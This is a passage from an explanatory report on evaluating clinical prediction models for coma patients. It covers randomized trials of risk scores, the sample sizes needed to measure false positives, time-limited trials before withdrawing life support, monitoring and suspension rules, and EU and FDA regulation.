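A silent trial also raises a question of consent. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that the researchers may hold information that could have helped a patient. In coma care, the hardest case would be a silent model that predicts recovery for someone whose doctors are about to stop treatment. Researchers need to decide before the trial whether they would tell the doctors.

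### Randomizing who sees the forecast

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model and then compare how the two groups' patients fare. They randomize whole clusters, such as wards or clinics, partly because a doctor who sees forecasts for some patients may treat the others differently. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts a model gives weaker evidence, since other policies and general trends in outcomes can change at the same time.

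In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. They randomized 74 units at four American hospitals. In half of them, staff saw a green, yellow or red risk score for each patient. The main analysis included 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the score (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without it (0.95%). After adjustment, the rate of death was 36% lower with the score (95% interval, 22% to 47%).

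The benefit may be smaller than that. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out people who died after an emergency transfer to intensive care. These transfers were about 25% more common with the score, which could have excluded some deaths from the count.

The researchers were right to compare outcomes instead of accuracy. They had trained the model to predict several events, including transfer to intensive care, so an accuracy test would have counted a transfer prompted by a red score as a correct forecast.

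The trial excluded patients who were receiving comfort care or had a do-not-resuscitate order. It is good evidence about a warning that prompts staff to do more for a patient, but not about a forecast that leads them to stop treatment.

A trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee comes somewhat closer. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes how an algorithm scored patients at all 15 clinics every week on their need for palliative care, rather than their risk of death. At seven clinics, staff offered each flagged patient a palliative care visit unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours. At the other eight, nobody acted on the score, so the researchers could see what happened to similar flagged patients there.

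| Outcome | Clinics that acted on the score | Other clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 130 of 296 (43.9%) | 22 of 266 (8.3%) |
| Died within 24 weeks | 92 of 296 (31.1%) | 87 of 266 (32.7%) |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days, among those who died | 6 of 92 (6.5%) | 14 of 87 (16.1%) |

Patients received less intensive treatment at the end of life, and there was no sign that they died sooner. But the trial was too small to rule out a difference in mortality of several percentage points, partly because it randomized patients by clinic. Patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar care, so each adds less information than an individually randomized patient would. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between them. Parikh and colleagues planned for a ρ of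 0.07 and had about 37 patients per clinic, which gives a divisor of about 3.5. On that assumption, the 562 patients provided about as much information as 160 individually randomized ones.

Small clusters reduce this loss but are harder to keep separate. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a display of risk scores for some beds but not others, over 10,422 patient visits to one 85-bed heart ward. The display made no difference to the main outcome, but clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, which removed them from the analysis. Sicker patients tended to move toward the displays, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomization.

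An accurate forecast may also have almost no effect on decisions. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a Dutch trial that individually randomized 1,303 emergency patients. The model predicted death within 31 days with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' intuition. Doctors saw the score after making a preliminary plan, and they changed the plan because of it for only 1 of 644 patients. Forty-five people died in each group. Since doctors hardly used the score, it can't have done much to fulfill itself, although their own judgments about whom to treat could still have affected its accuracy.

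A similar trial in coma care would need to measure recovery over at least six months and be very large. Suppose 30% of patients recover well under current practice, and showing doctors the forecast reduces this to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 8,000 patients in each group, and correcting for clustering would raise that number. The trial would also compare the model only with current practice, so it would not reveal mistakes common to both.

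For hospitals that already act at a fixed cutoff, an easier option is regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the cutoff with patients just below it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method to evaluate a hospital program based on a commercial risk score. The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff.

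### How many recoveries a test needs

A trial of a model's use doesn't measure the model's false positive rate. To measure that rate, researchers need patients who took the test, stayed on treatment and recovered.

Suppose researchers want to show that, among patients who would recover, a test wrongly marks fewer than 1% as hopeless. By the rule of three, they would need to observe about 300 recoveries with no such error to show this with 95% confidence. Each error raises the number required.

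| Errors seen | Recoveries needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Patients needed if 30% recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 1,600 |
| 2 | 628 | about 2,100 |

Even a good test could fail on its first attempt. If its true false positive rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that 299 recoveries will include no errors.

The calculation also assumes that treatment continues for every patient the test marks as hopeless, because the false positives are among those patients. Suppose the test marks 400 of 1,000 patients. If they fared like the Korean and Italian patients with two unfavorable signs, 60 to 100 of them would be alive but dependent on others six months later. Those survivors and their families would bear much of the burden of validating the test.

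### Evidence from other countries and from autopsies

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to prolong treatment by working where doctors rarely withdraw it, as in the Korean and Italian studies. Mertens and colleagues recommend such collaborations but warn that these places may have worse intensive care or scarcer resources, and that staff may make shorter or less vigorous attempts at resuscitation. A patient who would have recovered with full treatment could then die without any formal decision to withdraw it, and the death would wrongly count as a correct prediction. Researchers therefore need to record what treatment patients received, not only whether doctors withdrew it.

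Autopsies can provide evidence about patients who died after withdrawal. Mertens and colleagues cite two studies that compared prognostic tests with damage in the brain tissue. If a pathologist finds little damage in a patient whose test result was considered hopeless, the forecast was probably wrong. Severe damage supports the forecast, as in the seven autopsies that Rothstein cited in defense of the nerve test.

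But to estimate a patient's chance of recovery from the damage found at autopsy, pathologists need to know how much damage people can survive and still recover well. They can't examine the brains of living survivors in the same way, so moderate damage is the hardest to interpret. Some of the damage may also have occurred after the test, including while the patient was dying. Families have to consent to an autopsy, and those who do may not be typical. Autopsies are therefore better for finding a few clear mistakes than for measuring an error rate.

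### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that developers who want to improve treatment decisions consider models that predict the outcome under a particular treatment. For a coma patient, such a model could estimate the chance of a good recovery if full life support continues for another two weeks.

The developers need records of which treatment each patient received and when, and of everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the chance of recovery. They can then use weighting and censoring to correct for the patients whose treatment stopped, as long as some patients of every kind continued treatment.

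Another kind of model predicts the benefit of treatment, meaning the difference it makes for patients with the same characteristics, x:

benefit(x) = chance of a good outcome with treatment − chance of a good outcome without it

In the radiotherapy example, the benefit was zero for slow tumors and 20 percentage points for fast ones, so a center that used these figures would have treated the right patients.

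Patients who depend on life support have almost no chance of a good recovery without it, so the benefit of life support nearly equals the chance of a good recovery with it. When life support is withdrawn, developers cannot observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

For most other treatments, the best data come from trials that randomize the treatment itself, but these have to be large. A trial just large enough to measure the average benefit precisely would need four times as many people to measure the difference in benefit between two equal halves of its patients with the same precision. Each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again.

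Before running an expensive trial, developers can use old records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed a new model. *AI as an intervention* recommends this method, called off-policy evaluation, alongside silent trials. Off-policy evaluation can help developers choose which model to test, but it depends on information about past decisions and can't replace missing outcomes.

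### Continuing treatment in order to learn

Continuing treatment is the most direct check on a poor prognosis, but Mertens and colleagues call it arguably harmful to the patient when the forecast is credible. The forecast's credibility, however, may itself be in dispute. If the evidence for a test comes mostly from patients who died after treatment was withdrawn, doctors have less reason to be sure that further treatment would be futile. That uncertainty is a good reason to inform families of it, but it doesn't entitle researchers to keep a patient on a ventilator against the patient's known wishes, since the benefit of what they learn would go to other people.

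The simplest randomized trial, which would assign half of the patients with an indeterminate prognosis to withdrawal of life support and half to continued treatment, is hard to defend even if their families agree. European guidelines already advise doctors to keep observing these patients, and a substantial share of them recover well. A family's consent wouldn't make it reasonable to end treatment at random for a patient who might recover and had never refused life support.

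Randomizing a delay is easier to justify because the trial would not cause anyone to lose treatment. Researchers would approach only families who had already decided with the doctors, after the recommended period of observation, to withdraw treatment. Doctors would withdraw treatment from half the patients as planned and continue it for another week in the other half before reconsidering with the family.

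Suppose 400 families agree and 8 of the 200 patients in the delayed group eventually recover well. That is a recovery rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, among patients whom doctors would otherwise have stopped treating. Because the delay was assigned at random, the result doesn't depend on doctors having picked the most hopeful cases. The trial would still miss anyone who needed more than the extra week to show signs of recovery.

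Researchers could estimate the same recovery rate more precisely by delaying withdrawal for all 400 patients. Randomization exposes fewer patients to the extra treatment and lets researchers measure the harm of delay compared with stopping as planned. That harm could be serious. Delay adds a week of intensive care and distress for the family, and some patients may start breathing without the ventilator but never regain consciousness. Removing the ventilator would then no longer lead to death, and the family might face the outcome it had tried to prevent.

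Consent would also have to meet a higher standard than in the trials of risk scores. Ethics boards allowed the American warning-score trial and the Tennessee trial to proceed without individual consent, in Tennessee because the risk was minimal. Researchers couldn't make that argument for delaying the withdrawal of life support. The patient can't consent, so the family has to judge what the patient would have wanted, soon after deciding to let them die. Families who agree to wait may be more hopeful than those who refuse, or less certain of the patient's wishes, so the results might not apply to patients whose families refuse.

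The reply therefore succeeds only for a narrow group. A trial of indeterminate patients can't answer the hardest question, which is how often a test is wrong about the people it marks as hopeless, because those people wouldn't be in the trial. But some families ask doctors to continue treatment after a test predicts no recovery. Hospitals could record the forecast before the family decides, then follow these patients for a year or more. The patients would not be a random sample, but any good recovery among them would reveal a false positive, and nobody would have prolonged their treatment for research.

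## Rules for acting on a forecast when the action cannot be undone

A family deciding whether to stop treatment can continue it for a limited time and decide again when they know more. If doctors continue treatment today, they can still stop it next week, but they can't restart it after the patient has died.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a coma patient would rather die than survive with severe disability, and would score a good recovery as 1, death as 0 and survival with severe disability as −0.4. If treatment continues indefinitely, the chances are 5% for a good recovery, 70% for death and 25% for severe disability, so the expected score is 0.05 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.05. Stopping now scores 0, so it is the better of these two options.

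The family could also wait a week, which counts as a loss of 0.01 for the extra burden on the patient. By then, a hopeful sign will have appeared in 80% of the patients who would recover well and in 10% of the others. Doctors continue treatment only for patients who show the sign. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients like this one.

| Outcome if treatment continues | Patients | Patients with the sign |
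|---|---|---|
| Good recovery | 50 | 40 |
| Severe disability | 250 | 25 |
| Death | 700 | 70 |

Per patient, the 40 good recoveries add 0.04, the 25 survivors with severe disability subtract 0.01, and the week of waiting subtracts another 0.01. Waiting therefore scores +0.02 and is the best option, although 10 patients who would have recovered still die because the sign fails to identify them.

The answer depends on the inputs. Stopping now scores 0 in every row below.

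| Change to the example | Continue indefinitely | Wait a week | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | +0.02 | Wait |
| Good recovery has a 2% chance and death 73% | −0.08 | −0.004 | Stop now |
| Severe disability scores 0, the same as death | +0.05 | +0.03 | Continue |
| Severe disability scores −2 | −0.45 | −0.02 | Stop now |
| The week costs 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.02 | Stop now |
| The sign detects 50% of recoveries and wrongly flags 30% of the others | −0.05 | −0.015 | Stop now |

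The scores for disability and for the burden of waiting are value judgments, which no medical test can supply. *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes the ethicist Stuart Finder, who suggests asking the family how much burden the patient would endure in the hope of a minimally acceptable outcome, and what chance of success the patient would consider enough. Graham cites research showing that families often misjudge this, but they may not need an exact figure. In the example, waiting remains the best choice for any disability score between −0.1 and −1.2.

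The chance of recovery is a factual input, but self-fulfilling predictions can distort estimates of it. If a model was trained on records that count deaths after treatment was withdrawn as failed recoveries, it might estimate a 2% chance when the true figure is 5%. The calculation would then favor stopping treatment now.

### Minimum waits and time-limited trials

Medical guidelines already set minimum waits. European doctors wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before settling on a prognosis. According to Kusterbeck, American guidelines on brain hemorrhage advise against withdrawing life-sustaining treatment for at least the first 48 hours. *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* (2025), a review, recommends waiting at least 72 hours after an acute brain injury, or until the necessary test results are available.

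There is good evidence against forecasting earlier than this. Graham describes a study of 189 patients who arrived at hospital with severe head injuries and the lowest possible coma score. Six months later, 13% had a good functional outcome, although doctors expect very few such patients to survive. Graham also cites an estimate that 26% of patients whose treatment stopped within 72 hours would otherwise have survived, and that 64% of those survivors would have recovered well. That would mean nearly 1,500 good recoveries are lost each year in the United States. Unrecorded reasons for withdrawing treatment could make this estimate too high, as in the matched studies.

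Graham argues that 72 hours is usually too short a wait, but that brain injuries vary too much for one fixed limit. In Pittsburgh, patients with traumatic brain injuries who recovered well often didn't follow commands for nearly two weeks. But longer waits eventually bring smaller gains. After a severe head injury, the chance of recovering from a vegetative state is 33% in the first three months and 6% between six and twelve months. In the worked example, if waiting a second week doubled the cost and raised detection from 80% to 95%, the score would fall from 0.02 to 0.0175.

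In a time-limited trial, the doctors and family agree to continue full treatment for a set period, decide which changes would count as improvement or decline, then meet again when the period ends. *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* recommends considering such a trial when the prognosis is indeterminate. The worked example shows why a trial can help, but not how well hospitals run such trials. A trial that ends before the hopeful sign could appear only postpones the same decision. Doctors should reassess the patient at the end date, with the option of extending the trial, because otherwise the end date becomes a delayed order to withdraw treatment.

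### Suffering, scarce beds and the lost chance to withdraw

Waiting can prolong suffering. Graham gives the example of aggressive treatment that raises the chance of a good recovery from 10% to 25%. Whether that gain justifies the suffering depends on what the patient would accept, and for some patients no increase would be enough. The families of those patients should refuse the treatment, even if the forecast is uncertain. Medication can relieve some of the suffering, but sedatives can delay a reliable examination.

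A hospital with no free intensive care beds may have a good reason not to wait. Keeping 1,000 patients in intensive care for another week takes up to 7,000 bed-days, or up to 175 for each of the 40 good recoveries, not counting later care for patients who show the sign. If 1,000 other patients could each use one of those beds for a week, and intensive care raised their chance of survival by more than 4 percentage points, it would save more than 40 of them. The hospital should record the shortage as the reason for stopping treatment, because recording "poor prognosis" would make the death look like evidence about the patient's brain.

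The third objection concerns what Graham calls the "window of opportunity", the period when the patient still depends on life support. In the worked example, 235 patients without the sign would survive if treatment continued, 225 of them with severe disability. If a quarter of the 235 could breathe unaided by the end of the week, removing the ventilator would no longer kill them, and the score for waiting would fall from 0.02 to zero.

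Graham proposes treating aggressively at first and accepting later withdrawal of artificial nutrition and hydration if the patient won't reach an acceptable recovery. This would keep open the option of allowing death after the patient can breathe unaided. But Graham acknowledges that many clinicians see a moral difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it, that families may feel more guilt about a later withdrawal, and that some jurisdictions may require lengthy court proceedings. The proposal works only where later withdrawal is realistic. Elsewhere, doctors should tell the family before the wait begins that the chance to withdraw treatment may pass.

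### Independent signs and the answer "indeterminate"

After cardiac arrest, the two-sign rule protects patients best when the signs are independent. A model's reading of an EEG therefore shouldn't count as a second sign alongside a doctor's reading of the same EEG, and a model trained on doctors' notes shouldn't count as independent support for the doctor's opinion.

A model should also be able to return "indeterminate", for example when too few similar patients stayed on treatment. If only 30 did and none recovered, the chance of recovery could still be as high as 10%.

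Schoeffer and colleagues found that a forecast may depend heavily on how developers labeled the patients whose treatment stopped. Developers could run several models trained with different labels and give a number only when the models broadly agree. The forecast could still be wrong, since all the models could share an error.

An "indeterminate" forecast protects patients only if doctors continue treatment and examine them again. In the matched study of cardiac arrest, 194 of the 497 patients whose treatment was stopped had fewer than two unfavorable signs. Developers should also report how often a model returns "indeterminate" and what happens to those patients. Otherwise, a model's accuracy score could rise just because it returns "indeterminate" for every difficult case.

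### No automatic threshold for withdrawal

In the worked example, waiting is better than stopping when the chance of a good recovery is above 2.5%. If the patient would score severe disability as −1, that threshold rises to about 4.4%. A hospital that used one cutoff for everyone would ignore such differences in patients' values.

Prognostic scores can come to guide irreversible decisions even when nobody intended them to. Nina Massad, a neurologist quoted by Kusterbeck, says the creators of the ICH Score explicitly discouraged its use for bedside prognosis, but clinicians still use it that way. Massad and colleagues studied 12,426 stroke patients and found a strong association between higher scores and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, including early withdrawal. The association doesn't prove that the scores caused the decisions, because patients with higher scores are more severely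 ill.

May Hua, an anesthesiologist, doubts that AI would influence families much. Hua points out that intensive care scores already predict an 80% to 90% risk of death for some patients without changing whether their families want to withdraw treatment. Hua's doubt about families is reasonable, but a score can also influence what doctors recommend and how vigorously they treat the patient before anyone discusses withdrawal.

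Ayham Alkhachroum, who worked with Cobler-Lichter on the models that predict withdrawal of treatment, opposes using them to decide individual cases. "The models predict what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen," he told Kusterbeck. He thinks hospitals should use the models to check whether they withdraw treatment unusually early or give too much weight to age.

An automatic alert is easier to defend if it can only delay the withdrawal of treatment. For example, a hospital could require a second assessment whenever doctors plan to stop treatment but a model predicts a fair chance of recovery. A false alarm would prolong treatment by some days, with the burdens already described, but it wouldn't cause a death that hid the error.

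### What a human reviewer can add

Suppose a model marks 100 patients as hopeless, and 10 of them would recover with treatment. A reviewer who sees only the model's output cannot tell the 10 from the other 90. If the reviewer approves withdrawing treatment equally often in both groups, 10% of the patients who lose treatment would have recovered with it.

Now suppose the reviewer, after examining each patient and checking the original tests, objects to withdrawal for 6 of the 10 patients who would recover and 9 of the other 90. Of the 85 patients whose withdrawal the reviewer approves, 4 (about 5%) would recover, compared with 6 (40%) of the 15 whose withdrawal the reviewer opposes. The review is useful because the reviewer has information that the forecast did not supply.

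That information might be a sedative level, a patient's earlier statement about disability, or a misrecorded test result like those in the cardiac arrest data. A rehabilitation doctor, or one from a hospital that rarely withdraws treatment, can also help because they may have seen recoveries that the local team has not.

Reviewers should write down their own forecast before seeing the model's, because experiments show that even experienced clinicians defer to wrong advice from AI. This makes their judgment more independent but can't remove a bias they share with the model. If both learned from hospitals where patients like the one under review always died after life support was withdrawn, their agreement adds little evidence that the forecast is right.

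### What to record and monitor

Hospitals need to record the necessary information when they make the decision, because they can't reconstruct most of it years later from diagnosis codes and discharge summaries.

| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Each forecast, its time and the model version | Which prediction applied to which patient |
| Who saw the forecast, and when | Whether it could have influenced treatment |
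| The doctor's own forecast beforehand | Whether the model changed the doctor's mind |
| The time of any withdrawal and the reason: prognosis, the patient's wishes, organ failure or a shortage of beds | Which deaths followed from a forecast |
| The treatment given, including any limits | Whether the patient really had full treatment |
| Recovery at six months and at least one later date | Whether slow recoveries contradict the forecast |

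Limits on treatment are easy to overlook. Graham describes "no escalation" orders, under which patients keep their current treatment but receive nothing new. If such a patient dies on a ventilator, a database that records only withdrawals of treatment would count the death as one that occurred despite full treatment.

For each level of forecast, hospitals should track how many patients have treatment withdrawn, how soon, and how many of all the patients at that level recover. They should also compare patients by age, race, type of injury and treating hospital. A hospital needs to keep its figures from before it introduced the model, because recalibration can erase the gap between predictions and outcomes that would have revealed harm.

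A hospital can detect a problem sooner from treatment rates than from outcomes. If the hospital that lowered its threshold in the earlier example treats 200 such patients a year, it would see about 80 withdrawals instead of 60, and 72 recoveries instead of 80. Either number typically varies by about 7 in a year by chance. The hospital would probably notice the extra withdrawals, but it would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to detect the lost recoveries.

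### When to suspend a model

A hospital should stop showing a model's forecasts to doctors, at least until it has investigated, if any of the following happens:

- A patient whom the model marked as hopeless recovers well. One case can't establish an error rate, but false positives are so hard to observe that each one deserves an investigation.
- Withdrawals increase in any group by more than chance would explain, and the patients are no sicker than before.
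- Good recoveries in any group fall clearly below their level before the model.
- Doctors withdraw treatment before the minimum wait because of the forecast, or give the forecast as their only reason.
- The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes a test that supplies its data.

A drop in the accuracy score should prompt an investigation but not automatic suspension, since a useful warning can become less accurate by preventing the event it predicts. Stable or rising accuracy shouldn't cancel any of these triggers.

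During a suspension, the model can keep making forecasts that doctors don't see, while doctors follow the ordinary rules on waiting and withdrawal. Developers shouldn't retrain the model on patients whose treatment its forecasts may have influenced until they have decided how to label those patients.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with safeguards that match the risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

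Article 15 covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later uses. Other articles require automatic logs and monitoring after release.

These duties on oversight, feedback loops and logs don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them.

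| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties it will limit where product-safety laws give equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

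Systems already on the market before the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A developer could therefore keep selling an unchanged coma model to new hospitals after August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The rules for medical devices may change again before they apply. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would remove AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though it could add specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticized a similar change, proposed during negotiations over this year's amendments, because it would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful duties.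 The final amendments made that change for machinery but not for medical devices. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version of the device reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

Even if the current requirements stay in force, they address only part of the problem. The rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn, but a model that never changes can still lead to withdrawals of treatment that make its forecasts look correct. The oversight rule usefully names over-reliance as a risk and requires a way to override the system, but it doesn't require the overseer to have independent information about the patient. Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months, but some patients with brain injuries regain partial independence only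 in their second year. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not compare those recoveries with the original forecasts.

### What the FDA asks of monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies here on nonbinding guidance. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release and how to respond when it changes. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency planned to finalize this guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

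Under separate guidance, final since August 2025, a manufacturer can describe future changes to a model in a "predetermined change control plan". Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that this can bring improvements to market considerably sooner.

Faster updates help when medicine or the mix of patients has changed. But when a forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment, a plan for approving updates based on how well they fit recent outcomes could allow the wrong ones, such as the recalibration that would hide the extra deaths in the radiotherapy example.

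The FDA has asked for public comment on broader ways to monitor AI devices in real use, including how to incorporate clinical outcomes and user feedback, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Clinical outcomes would reveal more than accuracy alone, but deaths after treatment is withdrawn would still need to be analyzed separately. For a coma model, the FDA could require every change plan to report how many patients with a poor forecast stayed on treatment, and to use those patients as the basis for any claims about recovery with continued treatment.
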